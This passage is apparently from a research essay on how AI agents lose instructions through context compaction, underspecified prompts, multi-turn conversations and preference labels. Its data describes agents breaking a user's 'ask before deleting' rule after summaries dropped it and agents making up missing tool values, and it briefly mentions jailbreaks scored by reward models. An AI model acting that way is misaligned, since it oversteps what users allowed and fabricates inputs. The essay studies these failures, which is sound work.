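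|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| After compaction | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Constraint restated after compaction | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Effective retention | 0.11 | 0.055 |

Little of the constraint's effect survived compaction in either the multiple-choice or the free-answer test. Without the constraint, compliance was higher in the multiple-choice test, perhaps because listing "draft it" as an option makes the model more likely to choose it. But free answers are harder to grade. GPT-5.4 could not classify some of them, and effective retention ranges from −0.09 to 0.085 depending on how one counts those answers.

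Chen avoids using a judge by checking the agent's command itself, for example whether an email's recipient is outside the company's domain. This is more reliable, but it only works for rules whose violation is visible in a command, which excludes rules such as "think about the security implications first".

Wang and colleagues could not calculate a baseline or effective retention for the 126 constraints from natural GitHub sessions. The agents had worked with the constraints in view and sometimes repeated them, so deleting the original sentence would not show how the session would have gone without it.

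### Round trips

A round-trip test transforms a text, reverses the transformation, and compares the result with the original. The benchmark DELEGATE-52 does this with edits to documents. Researchers who study preference labels use a similar method when they extract written principles from people's choices and check whether the principles reproduce those choices. Because the original serves as the answer key, nobody has to write questions or decide in advance what matters.

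A difference between the original instruction and the reconstructed one shows that something went wrong, but not whether the forward or the reverse step caused it. A perfect match is not conclusive either, because the model may have guessed what was missing. If a summary mentions only "inbox clean-up, deletions", a model asked to reconstruct the user's instructions may add "ask before deleting" because people so often say it. The rule then appears to have survived, even though the summary left it out. An unusual rule makes a better test, since a model is unlikely to guess it.

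Round-trip tests also require a transformation that can be reversed. Splitting a file and merging the parts is a fair test, but a summary that omits things on purpose can't be properly reversed. Comparing the result with the original still requires one of the other measures, which has its own weaknesses.

### Estimating mutual information

Measuring mutual information would also avoid the need to choose questions in advance, but for real texts it has to be estimated. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to estimate it using only the probabilities a language model assigns to given texts. The paper studies systems in which a small model summarises a document and a larger one answers a question from the summary.

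The method takes N documents and has the summariser write M summaries of each. For every summary, a model then calculates how probable that exact wording is given its own document, and how probable it is on average across all N documents. The estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

Î(X;Z) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ log [ p(zᵢⱼ|xᵢ) ÷ (1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ|xₗ) ]

Here xᵢ is a document and zᵢⱼ is its jth summary. A summary such as "the patient received treatment" is about equally probable for every medical record, so the ratio is near 1 and its logarithm is near 0. A summary full of details from one record is far more probable for that record than for the others, so the ratio is large.

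The ratio cannot exceed N, the number of documents, because the average in its denominator includes the summary's own document and so is at least 1/N of the numerator. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log N. The main tests by He and colleagues used 20 documents, which puts the ceiling at about 4.3 bits. The medical records they used run to more than 5,000 words each. A summary gets the maximum score once it clearly belongs to one of the 20 records, and the estimate does not measure any further detail. Several of their larger summarisers reached the ceiling.

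Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly calculated the probabilities with a different model that had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Changing this model shifted all the estimates up or down by a similar amount but did not change the trends.

On a collection of web pages, higher estimates of mutual information went with lower perplexity, meaning that the model found the correct answer more probable (r = −0.84, R² = 0.71). The paper's introduction describes this as a correlation with the information rate, or mutual information per token, but the plot uses total mutual information. A separate analysis of medical and financial questions found that the rate was related to accuracy.

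He and colleagues also found that improving the summariser helped more than improving the reader. On the medical records, moving from a Qwen-2.5 summariser with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a Llama reader of 70 billion parameters with one of 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. Part of this difference arose because the small summariser was weak and the 70-billion reader was already good. Smaller readers did benefit from extra size. Still, the result fits the data processing inequality, which implies that no reader can recover what the summary omits. Most of the models did not use extended reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them.

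### Why the bits retained may be the wrong ones

A failed example from He and colleagues' work shows the limits of counting bits. The question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The summary gave her name, date of birth, drugs and the years of her operations, which would easily identify her record among 20. But it reduced most of the answer to "multiple metastases", when the record listed the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone.

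Such a total can hide the loss of a standing rule even more easily. Whether an agent may delete without asking is at most 1 bit of information, while a session may contain many thousands of bits about other things. A summary can therefore preserve nearly all the information and still omit the rule.

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on giving agents very large working memories, points out that if two histories produce the same summary, a model that sees only the summary cannot answer any question whose answer differs between them. This suggests a more useful quantity, the mutual information between the summary and one particular rule. An experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether each session contains the rule, then ask a reader to judge from the summary whether it did. A reader who is right 75% of the time, both for sessions with the rule and for sessions without it, has recovered 0.19 bits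 of the coin toss's 1 bit. Unlike the total mutual information, this figure does not rise when the summary keeps an unrelated detail, such as someone's date of birth.

### Removing, restoring and swapping

Chen found that agents broke a rule only in cases where a judge said the summary had lost it. This suggests that losing the rule led agents to break it, but a summary that drops a rule may also be worse in other ways, and the session it summarises may have been harder. An experimenter can isolate the rule's effect by changing only the rule in a summary.

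Chen did this with GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens with the rule present, so length alone did not cause the violations, at least in a session that short. These results are good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, but they do not explain why a summariser left it out. A sentence added by hand may also stand out more than one a summariser would have written.

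Restoring text also makes the summary longer, which could itself affect the results. Yao and colleagues controlled for this by pairing texts with the same number of sentences, where only one text in each pair contained the evidence for a claim. Including the evidence raised accuracy by 50 points on FEVER and by 17.8 on a set of clinical-trial reports.

A swap test uses one model to write the summary and another to act on it, to find which step is at fault. Chen tested every combination of three models in the two roles, running each combination 15 times. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

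| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 looks very reliable when it works from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the runs when another model wrote them, so its good record came mostly from its summarising. The summariser affected violations more than the agent did, but the agent also mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

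Such comparisons are valid only if nothing else changes. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) sets out a protocol that keeps the acting model, prompt, tools and environment fixed, so that only the supplied context differs. Even then, a difference in behaviour can have several causes. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested agents at the point where they should have finished a task. They stopped in 44.6% of samples when given a summary at a 2K budget, 77.2% when given only the latest messages cut to the same budget, and 66.6% when given the full history. The summary may have omitted or distorted something, or the agents may have used it badly. According to the paper, its experiments do not fully separate these explanations.

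### Stated instructions and unstated intent

All these methods need something to compare the result with, and for constraints this is nearly always a written instruction. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints by hand and inserted them into existing sessions, so they knew exactly what should survive. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 extract constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Their prompt excluded vague goals and inferred preferences, and required a quotation from the user for each constraint. This was sensible, since the model could otherwise invent wishes and then report that the summary had lost them. But it means that their first judge's finding, that 81% of constraints were preserved, applies only to constraints that users had spelled out.

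Every measure of retention therefore gives a perfect score to an exact copy of an ambiguous instruction. If a summary had quoted Yue's nineteen words exactly, the agent could still have moved messages to folders that she wanted left alone. Conversely, if a summary had correctly stated a limit that she had only implied, a strict comparison with her words would have counted it as an addition.

Measuring how much intent survives would require asking the person who gave the instruction. Before the session, Yue could have decided a dozen borderline cases, such as whether the agent may empty the spam folder. An experimenter could then check how often the agent matched Yue's decisions when working from the full session and when working from the summary. This would be slow, and people's answers can depend on how a case is described or change once they see the consequences. None of these studies collected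 such answers, and all of them began with an instruction that somebody had already put into words.

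## How much of what a person means reaches the prompt?

People leave a lot out of their instructions, usually for sensible reasons, and expect the reader to fill in the rest. A language model can often do this, but nothing in the prompt shows when it has guessed wrong.

### Why people leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean. In his best-known example, from 1975, a motorist has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The words give only the garage's location, but the passer-by also means that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. The motorist can work this out by assuming that the passer-by is trying to help.

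Instructions rely on the same kind of inference. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy an inbox doesn't add that next week's plane tickets should stay, because any sensible person would know. This works only when the two share the relevant background. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives an example where they don't. A bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays the rent immediately from the customer's current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

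Some criteria are hard to put into words. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of its examples is a parent who wants software to report when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent knows what counts as mischief but may be unable to list the criteria.

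In other cases, people leave a detail out of the prompt because they haven't decided it yet. As the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out, people commit to an end before they settle every detail of how to reach it. Someone may ask for a travel plan and discover that they object to 6 am flights only when they see one in the plan.

A prompt is underspecified if it fits several possible intentions. Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap, shown here with examples from Yue's inbox.

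| Gap | What the user has in mind | Inbox example | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable choice will do | The order of the suggestions | A default that the user can change |
| Underexpressed | A definite answer, not yet stated | Whether moving a message counts as acting on it | A question, or a guess for the user to correct |
| Indeterminate | No answer yet, though the user would care | Which old newsletters are worth keeping | Several options to react to |

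The wording of a prompt seldom shows which of these gaps an agent faces. Asking the user directly works well if they already have an answer, but a user who has not decided may reply more or less at random, and the agent may then treat that reply as binding. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm decision. However, they classified designers' assumptions about users rather than what users were thinking, so their taxonomy does not show how common each gap is.

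### How often models guess right

The case for short prompts is stronger than the rent example suggests, because omitting a detail does no harm if the model would have supplied it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models supply omitted details.

The study used three tasks that a company might automate: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each task had 20 plausible requirements, such as opening with a summary or warning travellers about the weather. GPT-4o extracted some of these from existing prompts and proposed others by looking for possible or actual failures. Three people then reviewed the list and kept any requirement that at least one of them thought important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checkers recorded how often the output satisfied each requirement, stated or not.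 The checkers that relied on a language model agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This threshold is demanding, since meeting a requirement nine times in ten counted as a failure. When a requirement was left out, models satisfied it less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average and 93.1 at worst. The three models tested, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, date from 2024 and early 2025. The reasoning model o3-mini did best, at 44.7%, so newer models may well guess more unstated requirements correctly.

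The models were good at guessing conventional wishes, meeting the threshold for 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, but for only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. Developers also write instructions for things that models do by default. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when the test prompt left them out.

*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) describes this as the difference between public and private intent. Public intent is what a model can predict from its training, and private intent is specific to the person. Someone who asks for "a competitive analysis for our product" will get the usual sections without asking for them, but if the product is for large companies and the prompt omits this, the analysis may describe the consumer market. Peng uses the data processing inequality to prove that a model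 cannot recover a private detail missing from the prompt. The proof assumes that neither the rest of the prompt nor the model's training carries useful information about the detail, which is close to assuming the conclusion, so how much intent is private has to be measured by experiment. In Peng's tests, which removed one element of a request at a time, models could restore the missing element in 31.5% of 2,520 combinations of element, model and language.

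Private losses are easy to overlook because the result can still look complete. Peng had people rate 60 outputs that had wrong details but had received full marks from a judge model for matching the user's goal. The people's average rating was 3.12 out of 5.

Sometimes a model has indirect evidence of what a person wants. Sikes and Sreedharan gave open models planning puzzles, each with the plan a user expected the system to follow, and asked them to name the user's goals, including unstated ones. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It found all of them and named no extra ones in 15% to 56% of the puzzles.

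Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama-3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. Outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. A person in a chat can see this and ask for bullet points, but a developer whose prompt serves thousands of customers may not find out for weeks unless automated tests cover requirements that the prompt never mentions.

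### Why stating everything can backfire

Writing every requirement down is only a partial remedy, because models can become less reliable at following each one as the list grows. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B with prompts that stated between one and 19 requirements. The models satisfied a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

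Some requirements conflicted. For example, a rule that product descriptions be easy to skim clashed with other rules about format. Performance also fell on requirements that had no obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples, where GPT-4o's success dropped by 81.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

They then used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state in Llama's prompt. It dropped about half of them, and Llama's average score across all the requirements rose by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where the score rose from 83.5% to 92.2%; the other two tasks gained two points or less. However, the search favours dropping requirements that the current model meets by default, and unstated requirements are most at risk when the model changes.

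Both models in this test date from 2024, and current ones can probably follow longer lists. The contents of the list also matter. A model has to divide its attention among nineteen rules about style and content in every answer, whereas it may be unable to do a task without a particular fact. Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. With facts missing, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the tasks, depending on the model. With all the facts in the prompt, they were unworkable on 5–28%.

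### When the details arrive one at a time

In conversation, people often begin with a rough request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects performance by splitting complete instructions across several messages. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

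Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions in this way, covering Python code, database queries, commands to other software, maths, table captions and document summaries. They ran each one ten times with 15 models. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. A model that asked a relevant question would get the matching piece, according to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). The model also got credit for its best answer at any point, which should have made the split version easier.

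Scores still fell by 39% on average compared with the complete instruction. Strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much as small ones. The rewording did little harm, since models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces in a single message. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

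Most of the decline was in consistency. Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model that failed in one run of a conversation could often succeed in another.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest from early 2026 in which accuracy fell by an average of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects that real users would cause larger drops because, unlike the simulated users, they change their minds.

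### Misread intent or a bad start?

Laban and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to models filling in missing details with assumptions, offering a full solution too soon, and continuing to build on it after the user has supplied the real details.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, published in February, argue that the models misread their users. They write the chance of a response R, given a conversation C, as a sum over everything the user might intend:

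P(R|C) = Σ_I P(R|I) · P(I|C)

The first factor is how likely the model is to produce that response given the intent I, and the second is how likely it is to infer I from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the first factor stays roughly the same while the second falls sharply. People express themselves in fragments, and the model interprets these as an average user would have meant them. For instance, it may treat a further detail as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. Liu and colleagues argue that because the fragments leave the intent ambiguous, neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap.

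Their remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a second model. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions, using five examples per task. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 48.5% with split instructions, 72.6% with the mediator, and about 91% when it received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking gained 20 and 21 points with the mediator. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, because giving GPT-4o-mini a summary of the conversation or a tool for retrieving earlier facts raised its score by three points at most.

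But the mediator's success also weakens the claim that the conversation is too ambiguous. The mediator receives the same messages as the original model, plus a few general rules, so it could not restore a detail that the user never gave. One rule is to ignore the assistant's earlier replies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from discarding bad answers, as Laban and colleagues' explanation would predict. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models of all sizes, but in Laban and colleagues' results models kept, rather than lost, roughly 60% of their performance.

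Two experiments by Laban and colleagues help separate the explanations. In one, the user repeats all earlier details in every message, and in the other, restates everything once at the end. The figures are average scores on four tasks.

| How the user gives the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
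| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A full restatement recovered about half of the loss, but both models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they saw the same list without the preceding conversation. Since the restatement leaves little doubt about what the user wants, the remaining gap is easier to explain by the influence of earlier wrong answers than by misread intent.

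In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained copies of five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to hold back or ask while details were missing. They then had each original model answer from a full list of the details, and trained its copy to assign similar probabilities to the words of that answer at the end of a conversation. The training supplied no information about particular users. On maths problems, the trained models recovered 75–100% of the performance lost when details were split across a conversation. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim about training, at least for small models and simulated users.

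So in these tests, much of the loss happens after the user's words reach the model. Liu and colleagues' account probably applies better to people who never mention the detail. The experiments couldn't test this, because the simulated user was always ready to reveal every piece.

### Do models notice a gap and ask?

A model that recognises a gap could ask about it first. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which they knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer. They asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash how many facts were missing from a set of logic problems. The models said "none" for only 0.6% of these incomplete problems. But when two facts were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, and none identified the right two more than 40% of the time. The models could solve the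 problems once they had the facts, so their weakness was in working out which facts they needed.

Those models were prompted to consider whether facts were missing, but agents at work usually have to think of this themselves. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three agents in 100 sessions each, on office tasks with details left out, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively, by which time a wrong assumption could have shaped much of the work.

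More recent models still don't usually ask about what a user leaves out. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, includes tasks where a simulated user wants information but leaves a requirement unstated. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Agents may instead invent what they need. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to make up missing values for their tools.

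The agents in *PersonaCUABench* checked with the user much more often when told to. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. An explicit request like Yue's can therefore help a lot, provided the agent still has the request.

### What questions cost

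Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude solution. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. They propose rewarding a model during training according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

Models ask users many questions that don't help with the task. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out. In Koutsopoulos and colleagues' planning tasks, models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similarly worded facts that made no difference.

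Extra questions take up the user's time and can make the work worse. In a test on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew, because irrelevant or unusable answers cancelled out the benefit of the useful ones. Some gaps are also harmless. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* calls a gap benign if the agent succeeds anyway, and outcome-critical if the missing information causes failure. Asking Yue about deleting would have been worth the interruption, but asking about the order of the suggestions probably would not.

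People may leave out the missing detail even when asked a good question. Koutsopoulos and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 people and compared their replies with those of a simulated user. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. Experiments that rely on simulated users therefore probably overstate how much missing detail can be recovered by asking.

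## What do human preference labels leave out?

People who can't put what they want into words can often recognise it when they see it. The parent who couldn't define "mischief" could probably still say which of two video clips showed it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this ability. People compare a model's answers, and their choices take the place of a written instruction. A choice is easier to give than an instruction, but it reveals very little about why the person made it.

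### From a choice to a training signal

Suppose a developer wants every copy of an email agent to behave as Yue wished. A judge reads a request to tidy an inbox, followed by one response in which the agent deletes 200 newsletters and another in which it lists them and waits. The judge picks the second response, and the developer stores the request, the chosen response and the rejected one. This record is a preference label, and a training set may contain many thousands of them.

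The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which turns the scores u(a) and u(b) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers a to b:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) ÷ [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

The formula's probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model also has to learn to score answers that nobody has judged.

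Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this step:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. If β is 10 and one answer scores 0.5 more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 148, so small errors in the scores can have large effects. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this does nothing to settle whose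 preferences count.

### What each step discards

Preference labels leave out the judge's reason for choosing a response. The judge in the inbox example may have thought that deletion is risky, that the user had asked only for suggestions, or that the list was nicely laid out, and the label would be the same in each case.

Judges also have to imagine details missing from the request, such as whose inbox it is. One who pictures a lawyer's mail may choose differently from one who pictures a shop's. Judges may even apply different standards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one judge, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

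When the developer stores a choice only as a win or loss, the strength of the preference is lost. The fitted formula uses agreement instead, so the more often judges choose a over b, the larger the gap between the two scores. This works if all the judges are making noisy readings of the same scale. But if every judge slightly prefers a, the gap is enormous, and if two equal camps have strong opposite preferences, the gap is zero, as it would be if nobody cared.

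Developers usually pool the labels and train the reward model without data on who made each one. Many also reduce several judgements of the same pair of responses to a majority verdict before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. A 51–49 split then produces the same label as a unanimous choice.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call all such missing information hidden context. It covers anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, including the judge's identity, the standard the judge applied, and lapses of attention. A reward model gives one score per answer, so it has to combine choices made in different contexts. Siththaranjan et al. prove that it does so using a voting rule called Borda count.

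An answer's Borda score is its average rate of winning against the other answers. Summing the rates instead of averaging them gives the same ranking. Suppose developers ask about every pair of three answers equally often, and that 60% of judges rank them A > B > C while 40% rank them B > C > A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, for a total of 1.2. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for a total of 1.4. C beats A in 40% and never beats B, for a total of 0.4. B therefore ranks first, although most judges prefer A to B.

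The proof rests on a property of the best fit: each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by actual wins. In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which give these predictions:

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
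|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The totals are right, but every individual prediction is wrong, and the one for A against B favours the wrong option. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, because the population does not have a single scale.

Including C changes the winner, even though no judge ranks it first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Adding a reworded copy of C would widen B's lead, because B would gain another full point and A only 0.6. Such near-copies are common because a language model generates the candidate answers. If the developer first reduced each pair to a majority verdict, A would win both of its comparisons and come first. A seemingly minor data-cleaning choice can therefore change which answer the model learns to give.

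B may still be the better answer. No judge ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour such compromises. The problem is that a developer can adopt Borda count without deciding to, as An and Du observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). An, Nakshbandi and Du show in *Differential Voting* (2026) that developers could choose a different voting rule by using a different formula to measure the error of the fit.

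However, no voting rule can recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method using only such choices can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

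Their Borda theorem also assumes unlimited labels and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another that every judge prefers, because correcting that pair would worsen the fit elsewhere.

### Learning a range of scores

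Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model estimate a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives an answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of a choice becomes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] ÷ √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardised gap into a probability. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of several fixed score values. A wide distribution suggests that the value of an answer depends heavily on something the model cannot see.

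They tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers. For half of the pairs, judges had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers pooled the halves without telling the reward model which standard applied to which pair. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the pooled set, a drop that showed information was missing from the pooled data.

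The distributions also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers compared average scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two points in the mean-and-deviation version and stayed the same in the other.

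Such caution makes sense when some judges were looking out for harm, but elsewhere it could suppress an answer that a minority badly needs. A wide distribution also doesn't show whether judges disagreed about values, read the instructions differently or were careless. The model still learns only from choices, so the proof about average benefit applies to it too. Collecting slightly more information from each judge may help more. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per judge can, under certain assumptions, reveal what types of judge a population contains, and that the time a judge takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

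### Working back to the reasons

Most datasets don't include reasons for the preference labels, so researchers have tried to infer them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses a set of labels into a constitution, a short list of written principles. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers start with written principles and train a model on them.

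A language model looks at a pair of answers and the judge's choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, and the researchers keep the few that predict the most choices. To test the final list, they ask a model to use it to label the pairs again. The reconstruction accuracy is the share of these labels that match the judge's choices, and guessing would score 50%.

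| Labels | Model | With extracted principles | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from three arbitrary rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs" | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Human choices from the dataset AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| The same human choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% |

The principles clearly carried information when the labels followed rules GPT-4o would not have guessed. They added nothing on ordinary human choices, because GPT-4o already shared most of the judges' preferences. The gain on the reversed labels is large, but reversing GPT-4o's own choices, without any principles, would have scored 72.3%.

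Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tried to improve the method after finding that many principles were far too specific. One principle was to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their versions reconstructed 93–94% of the labels in data the researchers had built from five known principles, but only about 61% of real harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF. A model given irrelevant principles about things like cats and dogs reconstructed 56.6% of the same harmlessness labels.

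The principles may not be the only cause of that low figure. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that the dataset's researchers agreed with its judges only 63% of the time, and 50 new participants agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Some of the missing information would have helped, though. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, Henneking and Beger raised accuracy from 73.8% to 76.8% just by showing the model numerical ratings of the two answers when it proposed principles.

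*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) separates the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines those verdicts into a choice. The executor matters because a list of principles doesn't settle what to do when one favours a short answer and another a detailed one. The paper compares a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote among the principles, averaging over three datasets and six model set-ups, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini.

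| | Original method | With refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, language model as executor | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, majority vote as executor | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Pairs on which the two executors agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |

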